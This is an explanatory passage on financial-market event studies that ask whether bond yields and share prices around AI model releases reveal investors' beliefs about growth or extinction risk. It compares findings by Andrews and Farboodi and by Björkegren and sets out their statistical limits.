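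Bond yields fell when new AI models were released, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were smaller and not significant.

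The evidence is only suggestive. Andrews and Farboodi compared the real release dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. After correcting for the many kinds of bond they tested, they found a p-value of 0.039 for windows of 15 trading days either side of a release and 0.132 for windows of 30 days either side. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields backwards and forwards in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows. Thirty of the longer windows would fill more than seven years if they were separate, but the sample covers only about three, so many overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of different releases, which works only if those effects add up.

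The paper's simplest model implies that an average AI model release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. If the second explanation is right and the effects add up, 30 releases lowered that yearly chance by about 2.9 points. Investors must then have started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or nearly 60% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought an extreme outcome was that likely in 2022, and then thought it less likely as better AI models came out.

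Three other explanations don't require investors to change their minds about extinction. AI might enrich people who own shares while leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off. Wealthy people who gain from AI may save most of what they gain and put some of it into government bonds. AI might improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Each of these would lower yields even if investors expected faster growth overall, and Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which is right.

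The results also depend on which models a study includes. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, 23 of them open models that anyone could download and modify. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero.

Investors may think open models make extreme outcomes more likely, perhaps because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. But open models might also spread AI's benefits more widely, or lead companies to borrow more for their own computers, and either could raise yields. The rise around open releases was also harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to whether Metaculus forecasters had moved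 their dates forwards or back, so his results don't support the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found.

Even if bond yields reflect beliefs about catastrophe, they are too coarse a measure to value a safety constraint. A constraint that removed a 0.1% chance of extinction over the next 30 years would lower both the yearly chance of extinction and the yield on a 30-year bond by about 0.003 percentage points. That is about one-thirtieth of the movement in yields around model releases, which researchers are struggling to interpret.

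Event studies of shares can also miss changes in the risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date doesn't depend on the chance that nobody will be alive to value them. The same is true of an abnormal return, because it measures a share against its benchmark. Suppose news raises the chance of extinction next year by one percentage point, and that lowers every share price by 1%. A developer whose shares normally move one for one with the index would have an expected return of −1% and an abnormal return of zero, because the benchmark would have fallen as much as the shares.
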